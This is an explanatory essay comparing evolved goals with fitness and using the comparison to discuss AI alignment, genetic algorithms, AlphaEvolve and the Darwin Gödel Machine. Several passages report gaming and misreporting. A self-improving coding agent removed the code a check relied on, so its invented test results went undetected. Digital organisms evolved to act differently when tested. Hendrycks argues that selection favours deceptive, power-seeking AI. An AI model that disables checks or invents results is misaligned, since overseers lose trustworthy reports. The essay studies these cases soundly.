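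In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues found that chicks also have a preference that doesn't depend on what they have seen. After spending some time active in the dark, chicks that had never seen an object came to prefer a stuffed hen to a red box. The preference was crude, since a jumbled hen attracted them as much as an intact one if its head and neck were still recognisable, and a stuffed duck or polecat attracted them about as much. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues found a similar preference for movement. Newly hatched chicks approached points of light that moved like the joints of a walking hen, but they liked points that moved like a walking cat's joints just as much.

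The learned and inborn preferences depend on different parts of the brain. When Horn's group damaged a small region of the forebrain, chicks lost their learned preference for the box but could still develop the preference for the hen.

In a farmyard or a forest, the first thing a chick sees that has a head and neck and moves like an animal is nearly always its mother. The inborn preference turns the chick towards her, and it then learns what she looks like. After that, it tends to avoid unfamiliar objects, so it is unlikely to form a new attachment to, for example, a cat. By the working definition, the chick now has a goal, because it returns to its mother from different places and after disturbances. Its genes don't specify that goal, since the same chick could have become attached to a box.

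Some birds use similar learning to choose mates. When Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise male zebra finches, the males later courted Bengalese females, even when they could have courted their own species. The learning rule had worked for their ancestors, which were raised by their own species.

### Where pursuit and fitness separate

Oystercatchers will try to sit on a model egg far larger than any they could lay. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who studied such cases, also found that herring gull chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a parent's head. Biologists call these exaggerated triggers supernormal stimuli. If giant eggs never occur, a rule such as "prefer the larger egg" works as well as a more accurate rule with an upper limit, so selection again under-determines which rule evolves.

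Tinbergen's models did the birds little lasting harm, but cuckoos exploit similar weaknesses and seriously harm their hosts. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest throws out the other eggs, then makes a begging call that sounds like a whole brood. So the warblers bring it as much food as they would bring several of their own young.

In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light much like a female's wing cases. The researchers put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted males within half an hour. The males ignored a wine bottle of a different brown. Ants attacked one beetle as it kept trying to mate with a bottle. This was a short field observation that didn't measure how much the bottles reduced the population's number of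 offspring.

Ecologists call a habitat an "ecological trap" when animals prefer it to an available habitat where they would do better. Mayflies, for example, find water by the horizontally polarised light that its surface reflects. In 1998 György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported that dry asphalt can polarise light more strongly than a stream does. Mayflies mate above the asphalt and lay their eggs on it, where the eggs die.

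Selection can also produce a preference that later proves fatal. Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan followed a population of checkerspot butterflies in Nevada that evolved a preference for a plantain introduced by cattle ranchers. Caterpillars survived better on the plantain than on their old food plant. When the ranching stopped, grass grew over the plantain and shaded it. The population died out because the butterflies' preference had followed fitness closely for decades under the old conditions.

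#### Contraception and small families

Human sexual desire used to lead fairly reliably to children. Contraception lets people act on it without having children. People also like having children, but often choose to have fewer than they could raise. According to United Nations estimates, women worldwide had about five children on average in the 1960s and about 2.2 in 2024. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, the level at which a population replaces itself in the long run. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023.

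Modern contraceptives cannot fully explain the fall in birth rates, because it began in France in the late eighteenth century. Small families might increase fitness if parents with fewer children can invest more in each and so leave more descendants in the end. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 using records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, together with their descendants. Children from smaller families did better at school and earned more, and so did their own children. But they did not have more descendants, so parents in that population who had small families ended up with fewer descendants, though those descendants had higher status.

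### How often evolved aims still track fitness

These cases are well known because they are odd. Researchers are more likely to report a beetle courting something else than a beetle courting another beetle, so the number of published mismatches is weak evidence of how common they are. Most wild animals choose food, shelter and mates by inherited cues and do well enough to keep their species going.

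Sometimes the match is remarkably close. Several female parasitic wasps may lay their eggs in the same host, and the young mate with each other when they emerge. If only one female has laid there, her sons compete only with their brothers, so she does best to produce just enough of them to mate with her daughters. When there are more mothers, extra sons can mate with other females' daughters. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton worked out the best proportion of sons for n mothers, which in its simplest form is

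(n − 1) / 2n.

This gives a quarter for two mothers and three-eighths for four, and it approaches a half as n grows. For a single mother it gives zero, meaning just enough sons to mate with her daughters. John Werren and others found that the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* follows the pattern well. A lone female lays roughly one son for every nine daughters, and females lay more sons when others are present. The wasp presumably responds to cues such as other females and their eggs, and she doesn't need to know anything about grandchildren to do so.

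Selection can also correct a mismatch between what animals pursue and what helps them reproduce. Cane toads, which are poisonous, arrived in Australia in 1935, and snakes that ate them often died. In 2006 Ben Phillips and Richard Shine reported that black snakes from areas with a long history of toads refused to eat them, while snakes from toad-free areas still did. The snakes did not seem to learn to avoid toads, which suggests that the avoidance had evolved within a few dozen generations at most.

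Something similar may be happening in people. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues found from church records that women's average age at first birth on Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, fell from about 26 to 22 between 1799 and 1940. They attributed much of the change to selection. If people who strongly want children have more of them, and their children inherit the desire, contraception will select for that desire. This takes many generations, however, and culture can change much faster. Evolved aims tend to track fitness when the cues behind them have long been reliable, and to diverge from it when the surroundings change faster than selection can respond.

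### From human evolution to AI

Large AI models are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers usually train them by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that improves the model's score. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says gradient descent and natural selection have much in common because both blindly adjust a system's insides to produce a required outward behaviour.

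Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines people who care only about genetic fitness. They would never have sex with birth control, and they would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, not because they liked the taste. Grandmothers would babysit until they became a net burden, then kill themselves. Real people don't think or behave this way, even though natural selection has only ever favoured reproductive success.

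In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues turned the example into a general argument. They defined an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well by some objective. Training is an optimiser, and the model it produces may be a second optimiser with a different objective. They called such a model a "mesa-optimiser" and gave humans as an example, with evolution as the outer process. They also gave a reason to expect the objectives to differ. A baby can learn from the pain of a stubbed toe at once, whereas a baby that cared only about fitness would have to work out how the injury affects its future descendants. Singh and colleagues found something similar in simulated agents, which achieved higher fitness when rewarded for avoiding thirst than when rewarded for fitness itself.

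In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) makes the same point about children. Most parents love their children, but few would feel that nearly everything of value was lost if their children's bodies came to run on silicon instead of DNA. He and Yudkowsky expect trained AI to similarly pursue things that went along with a good score in training, and these could diverge from what its developers wanted once it had new options. In a related essay, Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not.

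Yudkowsky's explanation is that false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which keep correcting an agent's picture of the world, but nothing in the world corrects goals that worked well in training and differ elsewhere. This seems right for goals that don't affect the training score. It leaves open how large the differences would be and how much correction developers could provide.

### Have people failed by evolution's standard?

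In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell rejects the premise that humans are a failure. He argues that success should be measured by the number of copies of human genes, and humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. He adds that if intelligence tended to turn a species away from reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders stopped having children. We know of none, but intelligence like ours has arisen so rarely that their absence is weak evidence. Cannell also acknowledges that we could only be asking the question in a world where our own ancestors kept reproducing.

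Critics in the comments on his essay replied that natural selection does not favour large numbers. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals. One of them, TekhneMakre, described a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms every member of the species. Let p be the proportion of individuals that carry the gene, let w be the number of offspring that a non-carrier leaves, and let carriers leave w(1 + s). The proportion in the next generation is

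p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps).

Because w cancels out, the gene still spreads if each copy lowers w for everyone, even if the species dies out as a result. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups, which can remove such genes. That is true, but selection within a species is usually much stronger, so a large population is not good evidence of what selection favoured.

The critics measure success by relative fitness, which has the same average across a population whatever its members do, so only individuals can succeed or fail by it, not a species as a whole. Their claim therefore has to be that many people pass up opportunities to have more descendants than others do. This is plainly true. Steven Byrnes (2025) observes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that if people didn't pass up such opportunities, men would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

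Kaj Sotala argued in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that there was no single goal that people could have failed to meet. Selection favours thick fur in a cold climate and thin fur in a warm one. Whether it favours bacteria that make a toxin can also depend on conditions. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours each trait at the time. On this view, evolution gave people a taste for sweet food, an interest in sex and a liking for art, and they still have all three.

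Sotala is right that fitness is not a hidden aim behind the traits. But the comparison with AI can hold without such an aim, as long as drives that once led to reproduction now often lead to other things, and Sotala accepts that this can happen. He objects to the stronger claim that human history shows trained systems will go catastrophically wrong by default, and the history of one species cannot establish that they will.

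#### What counts as passing on genes

Part of the argument depends on what a gene is. *A lot of people want kids*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, imagines a safe treatment that replaces children's DNA without changing their personalities. It predicts that many parents would be delighted, and concludes that people care about children and families rather than about propagating DNA.

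*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a recent reply to the book, objects that selection does not favour DNA molecules for their own sake. An animal could easily carry several spare copies of its genome in every cell, but this would not make it fitter. Selection spreads units of heredity together with their effects, so parents who want children like themselves want something close to what selection favours. The reply is convincing about the DNA treatment and weakens the silicon example, but it does less to explain why people who could afford five children choose to have one. Turner had raised a broader version of the problem in a comment on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, saying that inclusive genetic fitness is under-defined. Biologists know how to measure it in ordinary cases, but its definition does not clearly settle whether children made of silicon would count.

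Most of this part of the dispute is therefore about how to judge success. Nobody involved denies that there are eight billion people, that birth rates have fallen or that most people like children. Cannell and Soares can both be correct, because Cannell counts people and finds success, while Soares looks at motives and finds that people do not aim at reproduction.

### Which process resembles training?

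Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that the usual comparison between evolution and AI training matches up the wrong things. Evolution adjusted a genome, not the connections in anyone's brain, and the genome builds a brain that learns. He compares the genome to the program that engineers write for training a model, and a person's lifetime to the training itself.

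| | If evolution corresponds to training | If a lifetime corresponds to training |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the adjustments | Natural selection | Learning in the brain |
| What it adjusts | The genome | Connections between neurons |
| What guides it | Relative reproductive success | Innate drives, such as hunger and pain |
| What the genome resembles | The model's weights | The engineers' training code |
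| What evolution resembles | Gradient descent | The engineers, or an automatic search for a few settings |

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that people in the Stone Age and people today are separate training runs, rather than the same trained system in two environments, because each person's brain learns from scratch. A modern child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it, as one would expect from a learner with a sweet tooth. Pope therefore rejects the usual lesson that a liking for ice cream shows a finished system suddenly misbehaving in new surroundings.

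Pope says that to repeat evolution's result, developers would have to create a learner whose own objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more learning than the outer process had, and leave it to run without supervision. He thinks no sensible developer would do this. Developers adjust a model's weights directly and can train it again if they dislike the result.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds Turner's point that no genome could guarantee that an adult would want one highly abstract thing in every environment. Evolution's failure to produce people who want only fitness is therefore weak evidence that developers will fail too, since they can shape a model's learned connections directly. It would be stronger evidence if they could choose only the model's architecture and a few settings.

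Defenders of the evolution comparison reply that language models also have two timescales. Training shapes the weights over months, and the trained model then adapts its behaviour to the text it is given, somewhat as an animal with inherited drives adapts its behaviour during its life. On this view, the weights partly resemble both a genome and an adult brain. This comparison is loose, but so is the one between training and childhood, since a child does not start by predicting trillions of words.

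*selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* (title truncated), another reply to the 2025 book, proposes that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. A breeder chooses the criterion, watches the results and can change course. The experiments with mice and foxes suggest that this oversight would make mismatches easier to notice but would not prevent them. Garland's mice ran further, as intended, but their muscles and motivation also changed in unplanned ways, which separate tests were needed to reveal.

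#### Byrnes's story of Ev

Byrnes shares Pope's doubts about the usual comparison, but he does not find the alternative entirely reassuring. He asks readers to imagine Ev, a demigod who designs people 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. After testing her design in Africa and adjusting it, she leaves and comes back in 2025.

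Ev corresponds to the AI's programmers, and natural selection no longer plays a part in the analogy. The drives she gave people all still work, but people eat ice cream, explore imaginary worlds in video games, follow horoscopes, and take drugs to suppress their appetites. Byrnes thinks there is no point in asking whether Ev ought to be pleased, because that depends on what she wanted. He cares that she would be surprised, because programmers who choose an AI's drives and then leave it to learn and invent could be surprised in the same way.

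The story answers one of Pope's objections, because it compares lifetime learning with training and still shows a gap between the designer's aim and the result. But it depends on Ev going away for 100,000 years, which, as Byrnes acknowledges, programmers need not do. They can test a system before releasing it, inspect its workings and supervise it afterwards.

The lifetime comparison also provides evidence about how learned values relate to innate drives, which the evolutionary comparison leaves out. Byrnes says that he doesn't want to take cocaine, although it would strongly stimulate his reward system. A learner can therefore come to value things other than reward itself. But he thinks that over generations, technology has tended to produce things that trigger innate drives more and more directly, from ice cream to artificial friends. People make these things for themselves, unlike the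 oystercatcher that Tinbergen presented with a giant egg.

### What evidence could settle

Choosing a better comparison still leaves factual questions open, such as why human abilities grew so quickly. Pope attributes this growth to culture, which lets people keep what earlier generations learned. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survives, culture could change about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers already pass on accumulated knowledge through training data, so Pope expects no comparable jump in AI abilities.

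These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how to equate an update in a brain with a generation of selection. Many other animals have some culture. Songbirds learn songs from adults, and chimpanzees learn to use tools from one another, but neither has built anything like human technology. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* notes that Pope thinks we understand the cause of the human jump well enough that it supports nobody's forecast, including his own. His case is therefore only as strong as that explanation.

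Byrnes thinks it leaves out that people also judge which ideas make sense and build on the ones they keep, as well as transmitting them. Mathematicians, for example, developed most of their subject without computers to check their proofs. In January 2025 Byrnes judged that the AI models then publicly available could not yet do all this to any significant degree, and he expected a large change when they could. AI has advanced quickly since then.

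Researchers also disagree about whether an AI's good behaviour would keep up with its growing abilities. Pope and Beren Millidge think it probably would, because it is usually easier to tell what people want than to work out how to achieve it. Byrnes gives himself as an example, since he has no idea how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. An AI could learn that preference long before it had the ability. But Byrnes argues that knowing what people want is different from being reliably motivated by it, and that an AI's motives might change as it discovered options nobody had considered during training. Both points are plausible, and human history cannot decide between them. Researchers can test trained models directly by varying what the training rewards, putting the models in unfamiliar situations and checking what they pursue. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that even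 poor evidence of this kind should now count for more than an analogy with evolution.

Biology could still contribute by offering more than one case. In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) suggest looking for features that evolved repeatedly in unrelated lineages, as streamlined bodies did in sharks and dolphins. If very different starting points lead to the same result, the cause may be general enough to affect AI as well. They note that agency appears in many animals but is rarely strong. Predicting what an animal will do usually requires knowing its habits and limitations as well as its goal. Their tentative explanation is that consistently pursuing a goal takes a lot of information processing, which often isn't worthwhile.

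The comparison with evolution would be closest if engineers used an automatic search to invent a learning system from scratch, then let that system learn by itself. In 2021, Byrnes thought this was an unlikely route to general AI. Automatic search works best for programs that are complicated but take little computation to run, because it has to run them millions of times. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, and each trial takes a lot of computation.

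## Genetic algorithms and evolved AI systems

Byrnes thought an automatic search was unlikely to invent a general AI from scratch, but engineers have used searches modelled on evolution for narrower jobs since the 1960s. The best known is the genetic algorithm, which the computer scientist John Holland developed. It meets Lewontin's conditions, so we can use it to check how much of the account of organisms still applies when a person writes the rules.

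### One generation, step by step

A genetic algorithm stores each candidate solution as a string of symbols, often bits. In a real problem, the bits might encode the dimensions of a wing. In this example, the fitness of an eight-bit string is the number of 1s in it, and the population has four strings with an average fitness of 4.

| String | Fitness | Expected draws | Actual draws |
|---|---|---|---|
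| A: 11110000 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 00110010 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| C: 11101101 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| D: 01000101 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |

The computer draws four parents at random, with each string's chance proportional to its fitness. It pairs A with C, cuts both after the fourth bit and swaps the ends. The children are 11111101 and 11100000, with fitnesses of 7 and 3. It then pairs B with the second copy of C and cuts after the sixth bit, which gives 11101110 and 00110001, with fitnesses of 6 and 3. A mutation then flips the second bit of the last child, raising its fitness to 4.

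Average fitness has risen from 4 to 5. Most of the gain came from drawing C twice and D not at all, and the mutation added the rest. Swapping ends, or crossover, created no new 1s, but it combined the good halves of A and C into a string better than either. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, points out that the program can run these steps without any information about what the strings mean, because their meaning matters only to the fitness function.

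### The schema theorem and its critics

Holland wanted to explain why genetic algorithms should work better than trying strings at random. He considered patterns, or schemata, that fix some positions and leave the others open. For example, the pattern 111##### matches any eight-bit string that starts with three 1s. Every eight-bit string matches 256 patterns, so scoring one string provides a little evidence about each of those patterns.

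His schema theorem sets a lower limit on the expected number of strings that match a pattern H in the next generation:

E[m(H, t + 1)] ≥ m(H, t) × f(H)/f̄ × [1 − p_c d(H)/(L − 1)] × (1 − p_m)^o(H)

Here m(H, t) is the number of strings that match the pattern H at time t, f(H) is their average fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. The other two factors account for crossover and mutation, which can break the pattern. Crossover happens with probability p_c and can break the pattern if the cut falls between its first and last fixed positions, which are d(H) apart in a string of length L. Each bit mutates with probability p_m, and a mutation in any of the pattern's o(H) fixed bits breaks it.

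Two strings in the example match 111#####, and their average fitness is 5. Every pair crosses over, so p_c is 1, and the defining length d(H) is 2. If each bit has a 1 in 32 chance of mutating, the lower bound on the expected number of matching strings in the next generation is 2 × 5/4 × 5/7 × (31/32)³, or about 1.6. The actual number was three. For 1######1 the lower bound is zero, because every possible cut separates the two ends.

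Short patterns with above-average fitness should therefore spread. According to the building-block hypothesis, crossover then assembles them into longer, fitter ones, as it did in the string with seven 1s. The theorem does not prove this hypothesis, because it predicts only one generation ahead and a pattern's average fitness changes as the strings that carry it change. The theorem also holds for a completely random fitness landscape, where no method does better than guessing, so it cannot by itself explain why genetic algorithms succeed. In the 1990s Lee Altenberg argued that success depends on whether fit parents tend to have fit offspring after crossover, which depends on how the programmer encodes the problem.

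Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland designed a problem that should have suited the building-block hypothesis. Its strings had 64 bits divided into eight blocks, and each block added to fitness when all its bits were 1. Yet the genetic algorithm needed an average of about 61,000 evaluations to complete all eight blocks. A simpler program, which flipped one random bit at a time and kept any change that did not lower fitness, needed about 6,000. When one string completed a block, its descendants took over the population, and the wrong bits in its other blocks spread too, an effect called hitchhiking. Harvey found hitchhiking in Hinton and Nowlan's model as well, where it preserved genes that left connections to be set by learning.

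Other critics built "deceptive" problems, in which the short patterns with the highest average fitness do not occur in the best string. Crossover helps when good parts work fairly independently, but the programmer may not know in advance whether they do.

### How far the comparison with organisms holds

#### Who sets fitness

In a standard genetic algorithm, a person writes the fitness function, whereas in nature nobody specifies what counts as fit, and it changes as organisms change their surroundings. Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, argue that a fixed score can only select for what someone has specified. They contrast this with a 1987 simulation in which agents ate food from two farms with alternating seasons, and reproduced when they had gathered enough. Some lineages became farmers, which settled on one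 farm, and others became nomads, which travelled between the two and arrived at each in its summer, although nobody had specified either behaviour. The nomads depended on the farmers, because a farm became less productive if agents neglected it.

Writing a good fitness function can be as hard as solving the problem. Channon and Damper cite researchers who failed to evolve schooling in simulated fish because they could not state what schooling is. Toffoli makes a similar point about evolving a camera. If the fitness function rewards only a working camera, the search gets no guidance until it has nearly finished. To reward the right intermediate steps, the engineer must already know a lot about how to build a camera. Evolution did not have to produce a design specified in advance. The cheetah's ancestors could have succeeded through stealth instead of speed, and we describe the result as a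 design for speed only because we know how it turned out.

#### Development

Toffoli also notes that most genetic algorithms encode their solutions directly. In a search for the shortest tour of several cities, the genotype may simply be the list of cities in order. There is no process of development, so there is no equivalent of the shared colour thresholds in a butterfly's wing, which make some changes much easier than others. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, report on a workshop whose participants counted complex genotype-phenotype maps among biology's advantages over evolutionary algorithms, but were unsure which features of biological evolution matter most or how to reproduce them. Some programs, including Dawkins's biomorphs and the self-assembling tiles, do have a form of development, and these are the ones in which strong biases appeared.

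#### Self-maintenance

The program stores, copies and deletes a bit string, which does nothing to maintain itself. At the same workshop, the evolutionary biologist Steve Frank suggested that, as a result, useless parts of a simulated genome often carry no penalty. A cell, by contrast, uses resources to maintain each gene and make each protein, so selection tends to remove those it doesn't need. Jaeger denies that software can have goals of its own, and he considers the lack of self-maintenance decisive.

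#### Learning within a lifetime

The strings in the worked example do not change between birth and scoring. Inherited evaluations could matter to Ackley and Littman's agents because those agents learned during their lives. A genetic algorithm can include learning, but the programmer has to add it.

A plain genetic algorithm has selection but very little self-organisation. A string such as 11111101 has no goal because it does nothing. The search as a whole is goal-directed by the working definition, since it moves towards high scores from many starting populations, but the programmer chose that end state.

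### When the internal dynamics matter

The result can be very different if the bits configure a system with its own dynamics. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, applied a genetic algorithm to a physical chip made of cells that software can rewire. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, using 100 cells and no clock. The population had 50 strings of 1,800 bits each. Thompson loaded each one onto the chip and scored it by how much the output voltage differed between the two tones. After a few thousand generations, one circuit gave a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other.

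To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson fixed individual cells at a constant value. Fixing most of them made no difference, but a few affected performance even though no wired path led from them to the output. They may have acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts. The circuit also did worse on another area of the same chip and outside the temperature range in which it had evolved.

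Selection had scored only the circuit's output, so any physical property of that particular chip could contribute. A human designer would have ignored most of these properties and treated each cell as an ideal switch. The circuit shows selection and physical dynamics working together. It also illustrates under-determination, because its score did not reflect its dependence on one area of one chip. Thompson later obtained sturdier circuits by scoring candidates on several chips at different temperatures.

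*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of similar surprises in simulated agents. When Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, they evolved into tall towers that fell over. In another project, the simulator used coarser time steps for small bodies, so creatures with only a few cells evolved. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the correction that pushed the cells out also drove the creatures forwards. A program for repairing faulty software made a sorting routine return an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted.

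In these cases anyone watching could see that something was wrong. It was harder to tell in an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, in which agents had to learn which foods were poisonous. The edible items changed every generation, so agents could not inherit the answer. Some agents did very well, but their networks ignored nearly all the sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, and these networks reversed whatever had happened last time. Until the experimenters randomised the order, an observer would have said that the agents wanted food and avoided poison.

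Charles Ofria's experiment is the most interesting of these for the study of goals. He wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he had the computer test each new mutant in a separate environment and remove it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication, so some of them, without any awareness of being tested, passed the test and replicated quickly afterwards.

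Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection does not show how often such surprises occur. They say that the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to score and what they actually scored.

### AlphaEvolve

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models instead of random mutation. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system takes earlier programs from a database, puts them in a prompt and asks the models for changes. The system then runs the new programs and adds the highest-scoring correct ones to the database. To preserve variety, it can keep separate populations, or keep the best program of each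 length or level of complexity.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the loop as mimicking natural selection, with the evaluator as the fitness function. The variation is much less random than in nature, because a language model that has learned from a huge amount of human code mostly suggests programs that at least look sensible. Like an organism's development, the model makes some variants far more likely than others. But the model's bias comes mostly from human programmers, whereas an organism's developmental bias comes from its own evolutionary history.

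#### Its main result

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. Matrices are grids of numbers, and much of modern computing relies on them. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for two-by-two matrices that takes 7 instead of 8, and using it at two levels multiplies four-by-four matrices in 7 × 7 = 49. The saving over Strassen's method grows if a program splits large matrices into blocks and applies AlphaEvolve's method repeatedly. At five levels, which handles matrices with 1,024 rows, the saving is about 10 per cent. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* reports improved algorithms for 14 kinds of matrix multiplication in total.

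According to Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these algorithms by gradient descent, rather than evolving the algorithms directly. This took 15 mutations, which changed several parts of the program, including its loss function, the measure of error that gradient descent reduces as the program runs.

There are therefore two measures of success, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The evaluator assesses the final algorithm, while the loss function guides the search that produces it, much like an inherited reward signal. The evolved program also has internal dynamics, because it starts from random numbers and moves towards low error. By the working definition it has a modest goal, which selection changed, but the user set the wider goal of multiplying matrices in fewer steps.

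Setting that wider goal can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. This is the same as Toffoli's camera problem, though a language model's background knowledge should make it less severe. Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach doesn't seem to depend on Google's own models.

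### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that other people want. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and tests the result.

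A coding agent consists of a language model and a "scaffold", the surrounding code that gives the model its tools and instructions. Only the scaffold evolves here, and the model's weights stay the same. The process starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

- The system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
- The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code.
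- The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it works and can still edit code.

Even low-scoring agents can become parents. This mattered because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have missed that line of descent, just as a population in the NK model can get stuck on a mediocre peak. One run of 80 new agents took about two weeks.

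The evolved scaffolds let the model view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file. They also had it make several attempts and choose the best. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot benchmarks.

| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, with the original model | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
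| SWE-bench Verified, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified | 14.2 | 28.9 |

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of its problems during training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. The score of 50 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how well the agent writes code. The improvement is more credible, because the first and last agents used the same model and tests, and the evolved agent also did better on Polyglot. The Polyglot gain looked larger during the run, when the best agent solved 38 per cent of a 50-problem sample. Scores often drop when someone picks the best of many noisy results and then measures it again.

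#### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use evolution to stop the language model from writing out the results of tests it had never run, which it sometimes did in long sessions. The researchers' code marked every genuine use of a tool in the agent's records, and a hidden check looked for those marks in the model's own text, where they would reveal an invented result. One lineage actually reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that made the marks, although the agents had instructions not to change them. The fault remained, but the check could no longer detect it.

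The evidence doesn't show that the agent set out to cheat. It could not see the checking code, and the comment in its new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format. The model may have been tidying the code and made the test ineffective by accident. Selection would preserve the change whether or not the model intended that effect. Zhang and colleagues found that such cases were more common when agents could see the check, which suggests that models sometimes aim at the score.

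The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to an organism than a plain genetic algorithm is. Each agent helps to build its successor, and one that loses the ability to edit code leaves no descendants. But the agents neither supply their own language model nor choose which of them reproduce. Their aim of solving programming problems comes from that model's training and from the researchers' prompts, and evolution mostly improved how they pursue it.

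#### Later systems

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is likely to be. This measure is closer to biological fitness than a single test score is, because an agent can be good at programming but poor at producing better agents. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while it works on a task, so its scaffold adapts within a single run as well as between versions.

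The original Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, a system from the same year, lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This resembles the evolution of development, because a change can affect which later changes are likely. Like the original, these systems mainly evolve code around a language model. When researchers instead evolve a network's weights, for example with evolution strategies, selection acts more directly on whatever goals the network has developed.

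### Will market selection make AI selfish?

Companies also select among AI systems when they decide which ones to copy, improve and sell. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this selection will favour dangerous systems. AI systems vary, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others, so Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold. Hendrycks expects the most successful systems to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so a company using the first may outcompete a company using the second.

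Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people without work can be selfish in this sense. He also dismisses the distinction between natural and artificial selection. People may formally choose which AIs to build, he argues, but competition constrains them so much that the results reflect competitive pressure more than what people would ideally want.

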